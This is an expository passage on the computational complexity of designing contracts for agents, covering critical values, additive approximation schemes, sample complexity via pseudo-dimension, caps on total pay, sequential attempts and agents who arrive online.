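A single-agent job can have a critical value for every set of actions only if its costs are very finely graded. Feldman explains that whenever a higher share makes the agent change its actions, the new set costs more than the old one. If a service's costs come in whole tokens, each change adds at least one token. Thirty actions of at most 10,000 tokens each cost at most 300,000 tokens in total, so the job has at most 300,000 critical values, even though there are about a billion sets of actions.

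In the query-complexity proof, by contrast, each action costs twice as much as the one before, so the thirtieth costs more than 500 million times as much as the first.

With 300,000 critical values, a firm would need to predict the agent's best response about 600,000 times to find the exact best contract. That takes little computation if each prediction is fast, but whole-number costs do not make the predictions any easier when f is submodular.

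For complements, Ezra and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time adapts to the job. It starts by paying nobody, then repeatedly finds the cheapest contract with a higher probability of success than the best one so far. To do this, it tests a list of contracts chosen so that none meets the requirements of any improvement already found, but at least one meets those of any cheaper improvement. If every test fails, the cheapest improvement already found is the cheapest that exists.

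The algorithm takes polynomial time in the number of critical contracts, and a firm can run it without knowing that number in advance. The firm can set a time limit, and if the algorithm finishes, the result is exactly optimal. This approach is most promising for two or three agents with many actions each. With thirty agents that either work or shirk, almost every team may need its own set of shares, which again gives up to a billion critical contracts.

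### Measuring the loss against the value of the job

In the hard jobs with two agents and complementary actions, the firm's best profit is either zero or positive but extremely small. In the positive case of Ezra and colleagues' full proof, the two agents together must receive nearly all of the job's value, and the firm keeps less than one part in 10^19. If the job were worth $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the firm would lose less than a thousandth of a cent by using an algorithm that found no profitable contract.

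For hard cases from earlier sections, the table lists the usual ratio and the additive measure, which is the loss as a share of the job's value. The loss shown is either what the firm loses with a simple or random choice or, where the proof gives one, the smallest loss that a fast algorithm cannot rule out.

| Hard case | Loss as a share of the best profit | Loss as a share of the job's value |
|---|---|---|
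| Two agents, complements | 100% | Under 10^−17 % |
| One agent, submodular f, value queries only | 90% | About 0.003% |
| Team of specialists and generalists, gross substitutes | Under 0.05% | Under 0.05% |
| Team with a hidden group of good agents, submodular f | 5% | 4% |
| Two agents, gross substitutes | 8% | 5% |
| Large team, many actions each, equal pay | 30% | 15% |

The two cases with the worst ratios have the least at stake. If the best contract leaves the firm only 0.0035% of the value, drawing up any contract would probably cost more than the profit. The ratio might still matter to a firm that handles millions of similar jobs on thin margins.

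The additive FPTAS for complements described earlier works only for a fixed number of agents. For teams where the number of agents can grow and the value is the number of collaborating pairs, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues found an additive PTAS that requires all agents to have equal costs. Pashkovich and Skitsko extended it to agents with different costs.

The proof first shows that some near-optimal team contains only agents with enough collaborators to justify their cost. The algorithm cannot find this team directly, but it can use sampling to estimate how many of the team's members each well-connected agent works with. It then solves a linear program that allows hiring fractions of agents, and uses those fractions as the probabilities of hiring each agent.

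This result settles the theoretical question, but the algorithm is not yet practical. When the error parameter is 0.1, the algorithm treats an agent as well connected if it works with at least a millionth of all the agents. With fewer than a million agents, every agent that has at least one collaborator counts as well connected.

### Learning one share for many agents

A firm that hires many different agents may want to offer them all the same share. Suppose it learns the costs and success functions of a sample of agents and chooses the share that would have earned it the most from them. How large must the sample be for that share to work well with new agents too?

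The answer depends on the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of profit the firm can produce by varying the share. Feldman reports that it grows only with the logarithm of N, the maximum number of critical values that any of the agents has. The upper limit follows from a short count:

1. Take d agents and set a profit target for each. Between two critical values, the profit from an agent falls steadily as the share rises, so it crosses the target at most once. It may also jump across the target at a critical value.
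2. Each agent's profit therefore crosses its target at most 2N + 1 times as the share goes from 0 to 1. With d agents, the firm can produce at most d(2N + 1) + 1 different patterns of hits and misses.
3. The pseudo-dimension is the largest d for which all 2^d patterns are possible, so 2^d can be at most d(2N + 1) + 1.

With thirty actions and gross substitutes, the number of critical values N is at most 465, which limits d to 13. Even if each of the roughly one billion sets of actions has its own critical value, d is at most 36. The usual bound on the sample size grows roughly in proportion to d, so the bound less than triples when the number of critical values rises from 465 to a billion.

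A huge number of critical values is therefore a much smaller obstacle to learning than to listing them all. But each item in the sample is a complete description of an agent, not the result of one job. A firm that sees only successes and failures still has to pay for all the test runs described earlier, and may also have to solve hard problems to work out how each sampled agent would respond.

### A cap on total pay

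In other respects, the basic theorems make the problem look easier than it is. For example, they allow the principal to promise its agents any share of the value, but a startup that has reserved half its equity for investors can offer its engineers at most the other half.

Such a cap can rule out every finite approximation factor when f is submodular. *One Action Too Many* proves this without assuming P ≠ NP, whether the firm wants to maximise profit, the probability of success or total surplus. The proof needs only one agent with two actions besides shirking, while all the others either work or shirk.

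Suppose the cap is 50% and the firm has a hundred ordinary agents and one special agent. The special agent can take a good action, which gives the job about an even chance of success, or a bad action, which adds almost nothing but costs very little. Even if the firm spends its whole cap on the special agent, the pay for the good action barely covers its cost, and the agent earns slightly more from the bad one.

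One hidden team of fifty ordinary agents changes this. When exactly those fifty work, the bad action contributes a quarter less than usual and is no longer worthwhile for the special agent, who takes the good one instead. The firm then keeps about 25% of the value of success. It keeps almost nothing under any other contract within the cap. There are about 10^29 possible teams of fifty, and queries give almost no information about which one is right.

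An additive measure does not help here, because the firm loses a quarter of the job's value, but raising the cap slightly does help. Ruling out a factor of 10 in this example requires that the bad action add less than 0.1% to the probability of success, so the special agent prefers it only slightly. A cap of 50.03% then lets the firm pay enough for the good action without any help from the hidden team. A firm in this position would gain far more from renegotiating the cap than from a longer search.

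A constant-factor guarantee is also possible under a cap if f satisfies gross substitutes, because an agent then never gains a reason to do less when others stop working. In the hard job, by contrast, the special agent abandons the good action when the hidden team stops. For additive f, an FPTAS exists under any cap.

### Attempts made one after another

The basic model also has the agent choose all its actions at the start. A coding agent can instead try one repair, test it, and try another only if the first fails. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) studies agents that work this way and are paid for the best result they obtain.

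If the attempts are independent and each either succeeds or fails, the firm's problem is easier. The agent starts with the attempt that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success, then works through the rest in increasing order until one succeeds or the next ratio exceeds the agent's share. Each attempt therefore adds at most one critical value.

Suppose a successful job is worth 1 to the firm, which pays the agent a share of that value. A quick repair costs the agent 0.1 and works half the time, while a thorough one costs 0.4 and works 80% of the time, so their ratios of cost to success probability are 0.2 and 0.5. At a share of 0.5, the agent tries the quick repair first and the thorough one if that fails. The job succeeds 90% of the time, and the firm keeps 0.45 on average. If the agent had to commit to its actions in advance, it would add the thorough repair only at a share of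 1. The firm would instead offer a share of 0.2 for the quick repair alone and keep 0.40 on average.

The easy case assumes that attempts fail independently. This will often be false for AI agents, because copies of a language model tend to fail on the same questions. Ezra and colleagues prove that when attempts are correlated, approximating the best contract within any constant factor is NP-hard, even if the job can only succeed or fail.

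While the agent in such a job is still working, it can learn only that every attempt so far has failed, so its plan is an ordered list of attempts. The probability that at least one of them works is a coverage function, so the proof can use the same hard coverage problem as the single-agent theorem.

This result may also exaggerate what a firm would lose. The agent's payoff from any fixed plan is still linear in the share, so a firm that tries every multiple of 0.05 loses at most 5% of the job's value, as before.

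When sequential work has as few as three possible results, the best linear contract may earn less than the best contract of any form by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions, even if attempts are independent. But if the number of results is fixed, a fast algorithm finds the best contract of any form.

### Agents who arrive one at a time

A firm may also have to make offers before it knows who else will be available. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2026) model agents who arrive in a known order, each available with a known probability. The firm must immediately offer each available agent a share that it cannot change later. The benchmark is a firm that knows from the start who will be available.

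For submodular f, a firm can still guarantee a constant fraction of the benchmark if the agents decide whether to work after all the offers are out. The policy adapts the square-root prices described earlier:

1. The firm sets a price for each agent in advance. It hires an agent who arrives only if that agent would add more than its price to the team so far.
2. It stops hiring when the team's total value reaches a limit, which keeps the total of the promised shares to at most one half.
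3. It offers each agent twice the share needed to make it work alongside the agents already hired.

Doubling each agent's share protects the firm against overlap with agents who join later. An agent keeps working unless the others reduce its contribution by more than half. Some agents may collect their share without working, but the team loses at most half of its value without their work.

The guarantee no longer holds if the firm needs each agent to decide immediately whether to work. Suppose a tester who can check the payment page arrives first, and another who can check the whole site may arrive later. If the first tester has to start at once, the firm must ensure that the tester's work will still matter whatever happens next, so it cannot also hire the second. If both decide at the end, the firm can hire both and let the first stay idle. With many such overlaps, the loss from immediate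 decisions grows without limit as the number of agents rises, though very slowly. For XOS functions, the loss grows without limit even when all the agents can wait.

Late arrivals also cause losses in the simplest jobs, where f is additive. Dütting and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee the firm more than 4/9 (about 44%) of what it could have earned by knowing in advance who would turn up. More computing power cannot reduce this loss, because the firm still wouldn't know who will arrive later.
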